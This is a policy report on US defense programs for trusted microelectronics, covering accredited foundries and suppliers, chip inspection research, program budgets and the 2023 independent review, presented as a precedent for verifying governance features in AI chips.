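# US defense trusted microelectronics programs as a precedent for verifying what is inside a chip

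## How a chip can differ from its design, and why the Pentagon took up the problem

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, relies on chips in nearly everything it fields, from gun sights and radios to radars and encryption devices, but makes very few of them. Contractors and their suppliers choose the parts, companies in many countries design and manufacture them, and even the lead contractor on a weapon often knows little about where a given chip came from. Since 2004, DoD has run a series of "trusted microelectronics" programs to make sure the chips it buys match their designs and contain nothing an adversary has added. It has cleared factories and suppliers for sensitive work, paid for research on inspecting finished chips, developed tags that prove a part's origin and, more recently, turned to data that commercial factories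 record during production.

### From specification to finished part

A chip that a contractor designs for one model of radar is an application-specific integrated circuit, or custom chip, as opposed to the commercial off-the-shelf parts that anyone can order from a catalog. In *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008) traced the route that a custom chip's design takes. The design changes form at almost every step, and often changes hands as well.

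The design begins as a specification of what the chip must do. The contractor's engineers turn it into code that describes how data move through the circuit from one clock tick to the next, often using some ready-made modules from other companies. Dean Collins, then a deputy office director at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), DoD's research arm, said in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* in 2008 that as long as a bought module does its job, nobody checks what else it can do. An alteration made to the design at this stage affects every chip the factory makes from it.

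Design software then translates the code into a netlist, which lists the circuit's elements and the connections between them. Other software places the elements and routes the wires to produce the layout file, the chip's final geometric description, usually in a format called GDS-II. Outside vendors supply these tools, and a corrupted tool could add, delete or rewire elements without any engineer noticing. Simply comparing the design before and after a tool runs would not be enough to reveal tampering, because uncorrupted tools also add circuitry, such as buffers that strengthen signals and branching wires that distribute the clock.

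Next, a mask maker turns the layout file into masks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer onto silicon. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Secretary of Defense, rated design and mask making as very high risk in *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), because the people who do this work have direct access to the chip's design database. The factory, called a foundry if it takes orders from many customers, then builds the circuits on a wafer. The Board saw a danger of unauthorized process changes and outright substitution at this stage. A saboteur there doesn't need to add a circuit, because slightly changing the spacing between lines or shifting a process setting can drastically shorten a chip's life. Foundries also make legitimate changes to layouts, adding metal to empty areas and cutting holes in wide metal areas so that the wafer polishes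 evenly. An inspector who compares the chip with its layout file has to allow for these changes.

Workers then cut the wafer into separate chips and seal each one in a package. Anyone who handles the finished chips at this stage can swap them. By 2005 companies abroad did virtually all of this assembly and most of the testing. Brian Cohen of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for DoD, told Congress that it made little sense to take great care to obtain a trusted chip and then ship it to a foreign company for packaging.

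A normal test can miss a hardware trojan, which is a malicious change made to a circuit during design or manufacture. The test confirms that the chip does what its designers intended, but a trojan can stay dormant until a set date or event. Collins thought that an extra 1,000 transistors would probably go unnoticed among a billion. By 2015, when the House Armed Services Committee held its hearing *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics*, the largest commercial chip had 20 billion, so the same trojan would make up one transistor in 20 million. Brett Hamilton, a Navy engineer, testified there that altering one transistor may be enough to make a chip fail at random, but that adding a hidden kill switch takes a great deal of knowledge about the design. Keeping the design secret therefore also gives some protection against more precise tampering.

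A correctly manufactured chip can still do the wrong thing in the field, because some chips receive their final function only after they leave the factory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a standard part with rewirable logic, and its user loads a configuration file, called a bitstream, that determines what the circuit does. Processors load firmware in a similar way. The Board found that FPGAs of the time offered limited protection against altered configuration files, and it feared that nobody could detect a matched change to hardware and software.

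### What there is to check

DoD officials say a chip supply should have three properties. Integrity means that a chip works as designed and contains nothing harmful that someone added. Confidentiality means that unauthorized people have not obtained the design or its secrets. Availability means that DoD can get the chip when it needs it, for as long as the weapon that uses it stays in service, which may be decades. Cohen (2007), in *Integrated Circuits Supply Chain Issues in a Global Commercial Market*, listed the corresponding threats as tampering, theft of designs and denial of access. Measures against one threat can leave another unaddressed. For example, a single well-guarded factory may protect integrity and confidentiality, but DoD still loses its supply if the owner closes the factory.

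For anyone who holds a finished chip and wants to know what it is, it helps to separate three questions:

- Is the required circuit present?
- Is anything else present?
- Did this part come from the stated maker?

Ordinary testing can largely show that the required circuit is present, since an engineer can feed in signals and compare the output with the specification. Showing that nothing else is present is much harder, because the inspector does not know what an addition would look like or what would trigger it. A supplier's clean record provides little assurance. Wilt and colleagues pointed out that an adversary who fears exposure may choose not to tamper with a given design, so inspectors have to examine each design separately.

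A chip's origin is a separate question from whether its circuit has been altered. Villasenor (2013), in *Compromised By Design?*, described counterfeits as parts that sellers harvest from discarded equipment, relabel and pass off as new. Such a part may have the right circuit and no trojan but still fail early because it is worn out. A new part with an authentic label can also carry a trojan that someone inserted into the design before the chip was made.

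Counterfeits were also the best public evidence that bad parts could reach weapons. Cohen cited the indictment of a Florida company accused of selling the Air Force and Navy more than 400 microcircuits and connectors for F-14, F-15 and B-1 aircraft. In random tests, DoD found that about 20 percent of the parts were counterfeit or failed to meet requirements. Cohen argued that if fakes made for profit can get in, so can parts altered with malicious intent. This evidence showed that the supply chain was vulnerable, but not that a foreign government had exploited it, and Cohen told Congress that he could not describe the threats in a public session. The Board's own example was a set of typewriters that Soviet agents intercepted in the early 1980s on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and modified to capture every document typed. The public argument for the programs rested on what an adversary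 could do, rather than on a disclosed case of a trojan found in a US weapon.

### How DoD lost control of its supply

According to American Affairs, DoD and NASA were almost the only buyers of integrated circuits in the first four years of production. By the 1970s the military share of the market was 7 percent. In 2005 the Board put it at 1 to 2 percent, based on a rough estimate of $3.6 billion in DoD-related demand against world sales of $214 billion in 2004. Ten years later a DoD official told the House committee that the share was below 1 percent, and one DoD budget document for fiscal year 2015 put it below 0.1 percent. The estimates probably differ because they count different things. The $3.6 billion included the chips inside ordinary office computers. Custom chips, which worried the Board most, came to perhaps $300–400 million a year, and the Board thought even that figure was too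 high.

Meanwhile, chip factories kept getting more expensive. In 2005, a full-scale plant for the 65-nanometer node cost nearly $3 billion (a node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer). The most advanced plants now cost tens of billions. Few companies could afford their own plants, so many US firms kept designing chips but outsourced manufacturing to foundries, which spread the cost of a plant over many customers.

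Most of those foundries were in Asia. Taiwan held about two-thirds of the world's foundry capacity in 2005, and China, a newcomer, already had 8 percent. Cheap labor had drawn the first assembly plants abroad in the 1960s and 1970s, but it no longer explained much. An industry study that the Board quoted put manufacturing costs only 7 percent lower in Taiwan than in the United States, and 10 percent lower in China. The Board gave more weight to cheap capital and government policy, such as China's offer of five years free of income tax followed by five at half the rate. It expected 59 factories worldwide to be using the newest and largest wafers by the end of 2005, 16 of them in the United States. Most of the 16 made only memory or processors, and at most three could have made trusted chips for DoD. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department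 of Defense* (2024) reports that the US share of world chip manufacturing, by sales value, fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent.

DoD did not build its own factory because of the cost. It had tried something similar when the National Security Agency (NSA), which needs chips for encryption, opened its own plant in 1990, but the plant fell behind as the technology advanced, and the cost of keeping up became prohibitive (Blessing 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). Cohen cited a rule of thumb that a plant needs annual revenue of three times its construction cost, so a new $5 billion plant would need $15 billion a year. He estimated that DoD and its suppliers bought about $1 billion of military and aerospace chips annually, plus $2–4 billion of commercial ones. Even if all those orders had gone to a single factory, they would have provided only a fifth to a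 third of the revenue it needed.

DoD also lacked the bargaining power to solve the problem. It wants small numbers of many different parts for decades, while chipmakers earn their money on millions of identical parts with short lives. The National Academies committee found that by 2024 leading chip companies did not seek DoD's business and sometimes avoided it.

### The warning of February 2005

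DoD had already begun to act when the Board reported. In October 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz had called for a strategy on trusted chips, and in 2004 DoD and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry program, which bought access to a cleared IBM factory. The Board approved of the program as a short-term fix but warned that it would not last. It predicted that chip design and production would become more global, and that a policy relying only on domestic suppliers would become difficult or impossible to carry out. The Board also said that DoD had "no overall vision" of its future needs and dealt with supply problems one by one as they arose.

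The Board's most consequential claim was that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication." It held that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering (taking a chip apart to recover its circuit) could reliably reveal unwanted changes. If this was right, DoD had to control the people and places that made its chips, because it could not rely on inspecting the finished chips.

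The Board printed thin evidence for this claim, a briefing slide by Randy Goodall of SEMATECH, an industry research consortium. Goodall compared the search for hidden changes through electrical signals to the traveling-salesman problem, for which no known method is both exact and always fast. Imaging from outside would have to resolve nanometer-scale features through the package and the upper layers of the chip. Both obstacles are serious, but they concern tests that leave the chip intact. By 2008, according to Collins, companies could already take a chip apart and report very specifically what was in it, though the job could take six months. The obstacle to reverse engineering therefore looked more like time and cost than impossibility. However, an analyst who dismantles one chip still has to assume that the others in the batch are the same.

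The Board called for "risk management, not risk avoidance". It urged DoD to work out which of its chips needed trusted sources, to fund research on designs that are easier to check, and to press for a national effort to keep advanced chipmaking in the United States. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented from the last recommendation. Hartwick supported the trusted foundry and better chip security, but thought it was not DoD's job to rebuild a healthy and profitable industry.

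DoD followed the advice unevenly. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) testified for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that DoD had gone a decade without developing an alternative to IBM for its most advanced chips. Research on inspection moved faster, and DARPA had awarded the first contracts by early 2008.

### The programs

The main programs came from the NSA, DARPA, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), which is DoD's own chip office, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

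| Program | Agency | Years | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | NSA; DMEA from 2016 | From 2004 | All three, indirectly, through control of people and processes |
| Trusted supplier accreditation | DMEA | From 2006 | The same, for more suppliers and more steps |
| TRUST | DARPA | Under way by 2008 | Is the required circuit present, and is anything else? |
| IRIS | DARPA | 2010s | The same, for chips without design documents |
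| SHIELD | DARPA | 2010s | Did the part come from the stated maker? |
| Split manufacturing | IARPA | 2010s | Is anything else present? (by prevention) |
| Quantifiable assurance | DoD | Under way by 2022 | Is the required circuit present, and is anything else? (from factory and design data) |

A rule requiring AI chips to carry a governance feature, such as a circuit that verifies a chip's location or reports its use, raises the same questions. An inspector would need to know whether the feature is in the chip, whether anything else in the chip can defeat it, and whether the chip came from the maker named on it.

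## Accrediting people and facilities: the Trusted Foundry and DMEA's trusted suppliers

The Defense Science Board held in 2005 that nobody can establish trust in a chip after it is made. If so, a buyer has to control who designs, makes and handles it, which DoD had begun doing in 2004. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. The government examines the supplier, and the chip itself gets little more than the ordinary tests.

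### A factory contract and a list of suppliers

The program began as a way to buy access to one factory. In January 2004, DoD's acquisition chief started a pilot with the NSA, according to the department's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress. The NSA's new Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) ran the pilot. *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (Glum, 2024) describes two contracts that IBM received, one for access to its factory and the other for security services.

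Access was worth paying for because DoD's orders are so small. TAPO collects designs from several programs and has the factory make them on a single wafer, which spares each program the cost of a full production run. Programs that need larger quantities buy at discounts TAPO negotiated in advance. The office also offers a library of standard circuit blocks and some packaging and testing.

IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Investors from the United Arab Emirates held a large stake in GlobalFoundries, so the sale needed approval from the federal committee that screens foreign investment. The committee required the contracts to continue under a US subsidiary with a board of approved US citizens. In 2016 DMEA took over TAPO's work from the intelligence community, and GlobalFoundries kept the contracts after a new competition. The arrangement can handle designs classified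 up to Secret.

Accreditation developed alongside the contract. In January 2004 DoD also issued guidance that its most critical systems should use only trusted foundries for their custom chips. According to *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), a page from DAU, the university that trains DoD's acquisition staff, the guidance increased demand for trusted parts. IBM could not meet all of it because many weapons use older kinds of chips, and because a chip also passes through design houses, mask makers, packaging plants and test laboratories. Mak testified that DoD opened the program to companies with mature technologies in 2006, and that DMEA and other organizations set the criteria for accrediting them.

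DMEA now accredits companies for eight services: design, aggregation (combining several customers' designs on one wafer), brokerage, mask making, foundry work, post-processing, packaging and assembly, and testing. People use "Trusted Foundry" to mean both the factory contract and the accredited network. Glum calls this a misnomer, and the name has confused debate about what the program achieves.

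### When a program must use an accredited supplier

DoD Instruction 5200.44 requires programs to buy custom chips and related services for "applicable systems" from a trusted supplier using processes that DMEA has accredited. This includes chips and services tailored to a specific military use. Applicable systems include national security systems, systems for which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact, and others that officials judge critical to a military or intelligence mission. DoD first issued the instruction in November 2012, and the current text is the Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024).

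When no trusted supplier is available, DoD can buy from another source only if the head of the DoD component, such as the secretary of a military department, approves the purchase after considering the risks. The requirement does not cover off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of what DoD buys, and would not cover a standard commercial AI chip.

DoD enforced the rule in at least one case. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes a program for military GPS receivers that needed a manufacturing technology no accredited supplier offered. DoD's acquisition office turned down the program's requests for relief. The program then drew up its own protections for using a commercial factory, consulted several agencies and won approval. Getting access to the technology outside the accredited and export-controlled supply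 chain took more than two years.

In other cases the requirement may not reach the factory. NDIA (2023), the defense industry's trade association, pointed out that DoD policy binds DoD organizations and not their contractors, so program offices have to write the requirement into their solicitations. Choosing an accredited company is not enough, because accredited companies do not necessarily give every customer the trusted service. DoD advised programs to specify a "trusted flow" in the contract. The custom chips in older weapons may already have come from an unaccredited source. Remaking them can cost too much or take too long, especially if the program has bought a lifetime supply, in which case the program has to find other protections.

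### How a company becomes a trusted supplier

A company that seeks accreditation signs a cooperative research agreement with DMEA. DMEA uses the agreement to sponsor the company's security clearances and to set security procedures suited to its work. The company pays for the agreement and for its own security infrastructure, security staff and data collection. The agreements also let DMEA acquire a supplier's designs and production processes, so it can have parts made on demand after the supplier ends a product line.

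At DMEA's request, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then decides whether to clear the facility and its people. According to PCB007 Magazine's *Defense Speak Interpreted*, DCSA physically examines the site and its security, while DMEA audits the company's procedures. Little of DCSA's work here is specific to chips. The agency supervised about 13,000 cleared facilities at the time, of which 78 were trusted chip suppliers. Glum writes that the accreditation model also allowed only companies fully owned and operating in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

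DMEA sets the accreditation criteria, and its public page gives them in outline. A trusted source must

- provide an assured chain of custody for classified and unclassified chips;
- ensure that there is no reasonable threat of a disruption in supply;
- prevent intentional or unintentional modification of the chips;
- protect the chips from reverse engineering and from attempts to expose their functions or weaknesses.

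NDIA's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024) lists what a supplier needs to meet these duties: cleared facilities and personnel, systems for managing quality and tracking design versions, a chain-of-custody plan with documentation, process controls, and internal and external audits.

DMEA accredits each site for specific services. On one Trusted Foundry Program supplier list, for example, a General Dynamics site in Arizona was accredited to design and broker chips, and a company in Simi Valley, California, was accredited to package and test them. The list also included DMEA's own plant near Sacramento.

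*Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), DMEA's certificate for BAE Systems, also placed the company's electronics business in Category 1A for design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing. It tied that category to Mission Assurance Category 1, DoD's older label for its most vital systems. Defense and Munitions describes 1A as the highest level, and Semiconductor Digest reports that GlobalFoundries' advanced factory in Malta, New York, holds it too. BAE's certificate did not cover mask making or foundry work, so a chip designed there still needed an accredited factory elsewhere. The certificate expressed DMEA's "confidence" in the organization's ability to deliver trusted goods and services, so it was a judgment about the company rather than any batch of chips.

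Inside the factory, physical controls mainly protect masks, wafers and scrap. A set of masks carries the chip's full pattern, and a rejected wafer may hold hundreds of copies that an adversary could take apart. Coleman's panel gave two examples of how a factory could protect them. For classified work, designers use a classified network, cleared staff oversee the handling of wafers and masks, and packaging takes place in a secured room. For sensitive but unclassified work, the factory has a procedure for scrapped wafers and stores design data separately, with access limited to US persons if export controls apply. The panel labeled these examples "notional", so they show the type of control, not DMEA's actual checklist. It also wrote that protecting classified designs is a matter of handling data and does not require a separate production line.

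Accreditation expires. BAE's certificate ran from January 2018 to January 2020. Under Instruction 5200.44, DMEA reviews accreditations annually. A change of owner can lead to a new accreditation. SkyWater's factory in Minnesota first qualified in 2010, and DMEA accredited it again in 2017, when SkyWater was founded.

### One chip's path through the system

Suppose a contractor needs a custom chip for a new military radar. The program office first identifies the radar's mission-critical functions and the parts they depend on, including the chip. It can ask the Defense Intelligence Agency for a threat assessment of the likely suppliers, and it requires a trusted flow in the contract.

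Cleared engineers at an accredited design house produce the layout file. They may use ready-made modules from other companies, whose engineers don't need clearances. The radar needs only a few hundred chips, so TAPO or an accredited aggregator combines the design with others on one wafer. An accredited mask maker makes the masks from the data and sends them to an accredited foundry. The foundry sends the finished wafers to an accredited packaging plant, and an accredited laboratory checks that the packaged chips meet their specification. Each company logs what it received and what it passed on.

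The radar contractor then mounts the chips on circuit boards and loads firmware onto any that need it. DMEA's eight services do not include this step. The Department of Defense separately advised programs to use cleared people in cleared facilities to mount and program critical FPGAs.

At the end, the program office can ask for the following evidence:

- a current certificate for each site, with the services it covers;
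- the clearances of the facilities and staff;
- custody records for the masks, wafers and packaged chips;
- records of which version of the design each company used;
- reports from internal and external audits;
- the results of the ordinary tests.

Only the test results come from examining the chip, and they mainly help show that the required circuit is present. The custody records are good evidence of where the chip came from, provided nobody falsified them. Because ordinary tests can miss a dormant trojan, the program office has to infer that the chip contains nothing else, on the grounds that vetted people following audited procedures would not have added anything and would have noticed if someone else had.

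### The 2023 review

The most authoritative public assessment of this inference came out of a dispute over what should replace it. By 2022, part of DoD wanted to move to quantifiable assurance, which judges a chip's integrity from data recorded during design and manufacture. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) examined whether DoD had prepared for the change. DoD told the Inspector General that it could not plan a transition until someone proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one. A congressional committee worried that no security model could meet that standard and ordered the Air Force's chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, to conduct an independent review.

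Coleman assembled 27 experts from government, defense contractors, chip companies and universities, who reached a consensus and reported in August 2023. In their view, Trusted Foundry focuses mainly on confidentiality and "assumes but does not verify" that good commercial practice ensures integrity. Clearances determine who may see a design but do not show that the wafers match it. The panel thought it was reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted the manufacturing process, but impossible to prove it.

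The panel also thought that DoD had been guarding the wrong stages. For advanced chips, it rated the risk to integrity as medium-low in mask making and wafer fabrication, but high in design, packaging, testing and configuration. In 2005, the Defense Science Board had put mask making in its very-high-risk group. Automation may account for much of the difference. The panel judged that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip or the process undetected in a leading-edge factory. If the panel is right, cleared staff on the factory floor protect the chip's integrity at the stages where it is least at risk.

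This second criticism applies more to the factory contract than to the supplier network, because DMEA also accredits design, packaging and testing, three of the four stages that the panel rated as high-risk. The panel's slides use "Trusted Foundry" for both, with one slide describing it as covering only fabrication and another including design and packaging. The slides also trace the program to IBM's sale of its chip business in 2014, although Mak dates it to 2004. But accreditation covers design only in part, because clearing a design house's own staff does not vet the people who wrote the modules it buys. The panel noted that design teams do not typically evaluate such modules for security.

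The panel's membership calls for some caution because it included employees of Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft, and Microsoft was leading the pilot project for quantifiable assurance. DMEA's director briefed the panel but was not a member. But the members also included the head of hardware reverse engineering at the NSA and a manager from Sandia National Laboratories. The panel recommended keeping Trusted Foundry to protect secrets and adding data checks to protect integrity.

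### How much the people add

Defenders of accreditation can cite the slides from Coleman's panel, which praised the independent, highly qualified assessors who work alongside the supplier to guide and ensure compliance. The panel recommended similar teams for the other protections it proposed. IBM may be an example, since MC Press Online's *IBM Receives Trusted Supplier Accreditation from the Department of Defense* reports that DMEA accredited the company for "embedded security services" tailored to another US chipmaker. Outsiders on site can notice a skipped procedure or an unexplained delay, and their presence makes wrongdoing riskier for employees.

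"Assumes but does not verify" is therefore too harsh a description of the process, though it is accurate for the chip itself. Auditors do check whether suppliers follow their procedures, and design records can reveal an unauthorized change to a file. But auditors can confirm that every employee followed the rules without comparing the finished circuit with its layout.

A cleared workforce also makes tampering harder, because an adversary has to recruit or plant someone who can pass a background investigation and then get the change past that person's colleagues. Keeping the design secret hinders precise tampering by outsiders, but it does much less against a cleared insider, who may already know the design.

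Glum's evidence that the program works is that no known malicious part has come from an accredited supplier in more than 15 years. Glum also counts it as an advantage that accreditation avoids after-the-fact reviews of each part, which could delay programs by years. But without those reviews, hidden circuits are less likely to be found, so the clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. There is also no public case of a trojan reaching a US weapon through an unaccredited supplier, so the record can't show that accredited suppliers are safer.

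DoD has since moved toward the panel's position. In June 2025 it issued a second instruction, 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025). The instruction still requires DoD organizations to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers "when available" and in line with Instruction 5200.44, but it also recognizes "evidence-based assurance" and risk-based methods that the head of the organization approves. Under evidence-based assurance, using an accredited supplier is one of five listed factors. The others are the handling of outside companies' intellectual property, the chip's security features, test and verification results, and precautions against counterfeits.

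## What the accredited supply chain cost and how much it covered

How often an accredited supplier is available for a custom chip depends on how many factories DMEA has accredited, how advanced they are, and how much DoD pays for access to them.

### What DoD paid

Most of the public record of the program's cost is in the justification documents that DoD sends to Congress with each budget. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) lists $50.8 million for Trusted Foundry in fiscal year 2010. Of that, about $26.5 million was for bulk purchase agreements, $7.1 million for partnerships with suppliers and $2.5 million for backup operations and planning for the years after 2012. Congress had added another $10 million. Accrediting suppliers took $4.6 million, or 9 percent of the total, much less than the cost of getting access to an advanced factory.

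The project later moved to DMEA's budget, which appears among the Defense Logistics Agency's pages. The table below draws on the Department of Defense's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support (DMEA)* and three Defense Logistics Agency documents: the 2017 and 2019 editions of *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* and the 2024 *RDT&E Project Justification*. The 2026 figure comes from *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support*, a page by HigherGov, a company that compiles federal budget and contract data.

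| Fiscal year | Trusted Foundry ($ million) | DMEA's whole budget line ($ million) | Notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 39.5 | – | Actual | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2010 | 50.8 | – | Estimate, with $10 million added by Congress | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2011 | 35.5 | – | Request | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2013 | 33.3 | 56.6 | | Department of Defense |
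| 2014 | 33.7 | 80.7 | | Department of Defense |
| 2015 | 27.2 | 82.7 | | Department of Defense |
| 2016 | 49.2 | 86.8 | Includes $10 million from Congress for work on trusted FPGAs | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2017 | 52.9 | 97.8 | Level under a temporary funding law | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2018 | 129.2 | 241.9 | Request was 86.7; Congress added $30 million | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2019 | 121.1 | 192.9 | Congress added $30 million | Defense Logistics Agency |
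| 2020 | 92.7 | 171.8 | Request | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2023 | Not listed separately | 201.1 | Congress added $67.5 million | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2024 | Not listed separately | 144.7 | | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2025 | Not listed separately | 137.2 | Request | Defense Logistics Agency |
| 2026 | – | 135.0 | Request | HigherGov |

Trusted Foundry received roughly $595 million from 2009 to 2019. This sum uses the amount requested for 2011 and a running total in the 2019 document for 2012 to 2017. That total implies that the program received about $43.5 million in 2017, not the $52.9 million in the table.

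Spending jumped in 2018 largely because DoD wanted access to GlobalFoundries' 14 nm factory, along with better design and test services for chips made there. The trend is harder to follow after 2020. Trusted Foundry made up between 53 and 63 percent of DMEA's budget line in 2018–2020, and if that share still holds, it would get $70–85 million of the 2026 request. DMEA's total fell after 2023 mostly because one-year additions by Congress, such as $35 million for radio-frequency chips, ended.

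Two budget lines share the same name, so it is easy to count money twice. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists a "Trusted Foundry" program with $7 million in 2016 and $69 million in 2017, under the original program's old number. Most of this money was for work other than the accredited supply chain. The 2017 amount included $19.2 million for laboratories that inspect chips and for related standards, $47.8 million for new ways to get trustworthy chips from factories without clearances, and $2 million for secure mask making. DoD therefore planned to spend more that year on alternatives to the accredited supply chain than on the supply chain itself.

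The second line fell to zero in 2018 because the Department of Defense moved its money to two new lines, mainly one called Trusted and Assured Microelectronics. The department said this new line would also support Trusted Foundry and supplier accreditation, so the old and new lines partly overlap in purpose. But about half of the new line's funding went to building relationships with advanced US manufacturers, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* reports that funding for the line ends in 2025.

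The table leaves out what accredited companies and DCSA spend on security and clearances, and the many chips that weapons programs buy with their own money.

### The GlobalFoundries contract

In September 2023 DMEA awarded GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract for access to its factories. GlobalFoundries (2023) announced it as a $3.1 billion contract, but that figure is a ceiling on what the government may order. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Sep. 20, 2023* (2023) lists a ceiling of $3.127 billion and $17.3 million obligated, or legally committed, which is less than 1 percent of the ceiling.

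Orders have grown since then but remain far below the ceiling. An undated HigherGov tally lists $188.2 million in total obligations, or 6 percent of the ceiling. HigherGov reports that one of the orders, for $26.5 million, runs for a year from April 2026. To reach the ceiling, the government would have to order an average of $313 million a year, more than twice DMEA's budget request for 2026. DMEA's budget does not limit the orders, because other federal agencies can also use the contract, but the ceiling is still a poor estimate of the program's cost.

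GlobalFoundries also won up to $1.587 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, according to NIST's *GlobalFoundries (New York)*. The Commerce Department made that award to strengthen US chip manufacturing in general. DoD benefits if the money keeps the factories open, but the award isn't part of the cost of Trusted Foundry.

### The price of a classified flow

Coleman's panel found estimates ranging from $200 million to $5 billion for the cost of adding a classified flow, the extra steps that let a commercial factory handle secret designs. It called these estimates "not credible without analysis and justification".

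The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest and equals the price of the entire new factory in Cohen's 2007 example. Some of the difference may come from disagreement over whether secret work needs its own production line, though the panel thought it did not.

DoD's budgets allow a rough check on the range. Between 2018 and 2020, Trusted Foundry received or requested about $184 million more than it would have at the 2017 level in the table, and access to the 14 nm factory was a main reason. The increase is an imprecise measure of the cost because it also paid for design services and manufacturing licenses, GlobalFoundries had costs of its own, and DMEA may have paid for some of the work from another part of its budget. Still, it is closer to the bottom of the range than the top. For one stage of production, the Office of the Secretary of Defense said DoD planned to spend $7.2 million to equip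 a commercial mask maker to produce Secret-level masks down to 14 nm.

### The IBM sale

IBM's exit from chipmaking tested DoD's reliance on a single advanced factory. For a decade, IBM had been DoD's only trusted source of leading-edge chips, which Mak defined as those with features of 90 nm or smaller. DoD could renew its contract with IBM for a year at a time, up to ten times, but its orders did not keep IBM in the business. According to Coleman's panel, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take its chip factories.

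DoD started looking seriously for alternatives only after IBM announced the deal in October 2014. Mak's agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), considered other accredited suppliers, other advanced US-owned factories and factories abroad. It concluded that none could replace IBM in the near term. The longer-term options, including inspection research, new manufacturing approaches and a government-owned factory, all had risks and limitations. Mak testified that DoD's strategy had addressed integrity and confidentiality, but not the risk of having only one source.

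DoD's budget documents from 2010 include $2–3 million a year for backup operations and planning for the period after 2012. That could pay for studies and perhaps some stored designs, but not a second factory.

DoD kept its supply under conditions that the government attached to the sale of IBM's factories. DoD was fortunate that IBM found a buyer, since the government would have had much less leverage if IBM had closed them instead.

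The dependence continued under the new owner after the sale. The 2023 contract was open to competition, but HigherGov lists only one bid. The Defense Logistics Agency wrote in its 2017 budget document that commercial chip sources "remain inherently unpredictable" regardless of how much the government invests.

### How many suppliers, and how advanced

The network was narrower than its number of accredited suppliers suggests. There were 64 in August 2014, and the total later reached 78. Of the 63 besides IBM in 2014, only 15 could make chips, and the rest provided services such as design, packaging and testing. Industry officials told GAO that DoD programs made minimal use of suppliers other than IBM, mainly because the others lacked IBM's technologies. By February 2024 the accredited factories included those of GlobalFoundries, SkyWater, Wolfspeed, Qorvo and ON Semiconductor, according to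 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet. Wolfspeed and Qorvo specialize in power and radio chips, so they are not substitutes for a factory that makes advanced processors.

The gap between the program's technology and the most advanced commercial technology has widened. In 2009 the program focused on IBM's 65 and 45 nm nodes, which were close to the most advanced in commercial production, and DoD planned to evaluate 32 and 22 nm the following year. DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process on March 31, 2023, nearly six years after DoD asked Congress for money to use the company's 14 nm factory. By then, Taiwan's TSMC was producing 3 nm chips.

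At the time of the 2023 review, DoD had no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm, and DIGITIMES reported that 12 nm was still the limit in February 2024. The leading AI chips of the time used nodes of about 5 nm or smaller, so no accredited factory could have made them.

This is partly because GlobalFoundries stopped developing newer nodes in 2018. Coleman's panel also thought that the traditional model of trust, which relies on controlling people, was incompatible with leading-edge factories, where machines do most of the work. The panel expected that imposing such controls there would cost a lot and add little. If so, more money alone would not extend the old model to the chips that matter most for AI.

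The government's largest effort to get past this limit is Secure Enclave, a program to expand US manufacturing of leading-edge chips for DoD. In September 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion for it under the CHIPS and Science Act. That is about five times what Trusted Foundry received from 2009 to 2019. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 percent of Intel using this award and the CHIPS grants it had not yet paid the company. Intel remained responsible for delivering the program. The award pays for manufacturing capacity and does not by itself make Intel an accredited foundry.

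Accredited factories have also continued to change owners. IBM's factory in East Fishkill, New York, which DoD paid to prepare for trusted work in 2009, went to GlobalFoundries in 2015 and to ON Semiconductor in 2023. In January 2026 IonQ, a quantum computing company, agreed to buy SkyWater for about $1.8 billion. Such sales can require a new accreditation, though they don't necessarily interrupt supply.

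### What share of DoD's chips

The vast majority of DoD's chip purchases do not go through the trusted supply chain, according to Coleman's panel. Most are exempt off-the-shelf parts, and some custom chips also come from unaccredited suppliers. The panel gave no percentages for these purchases.

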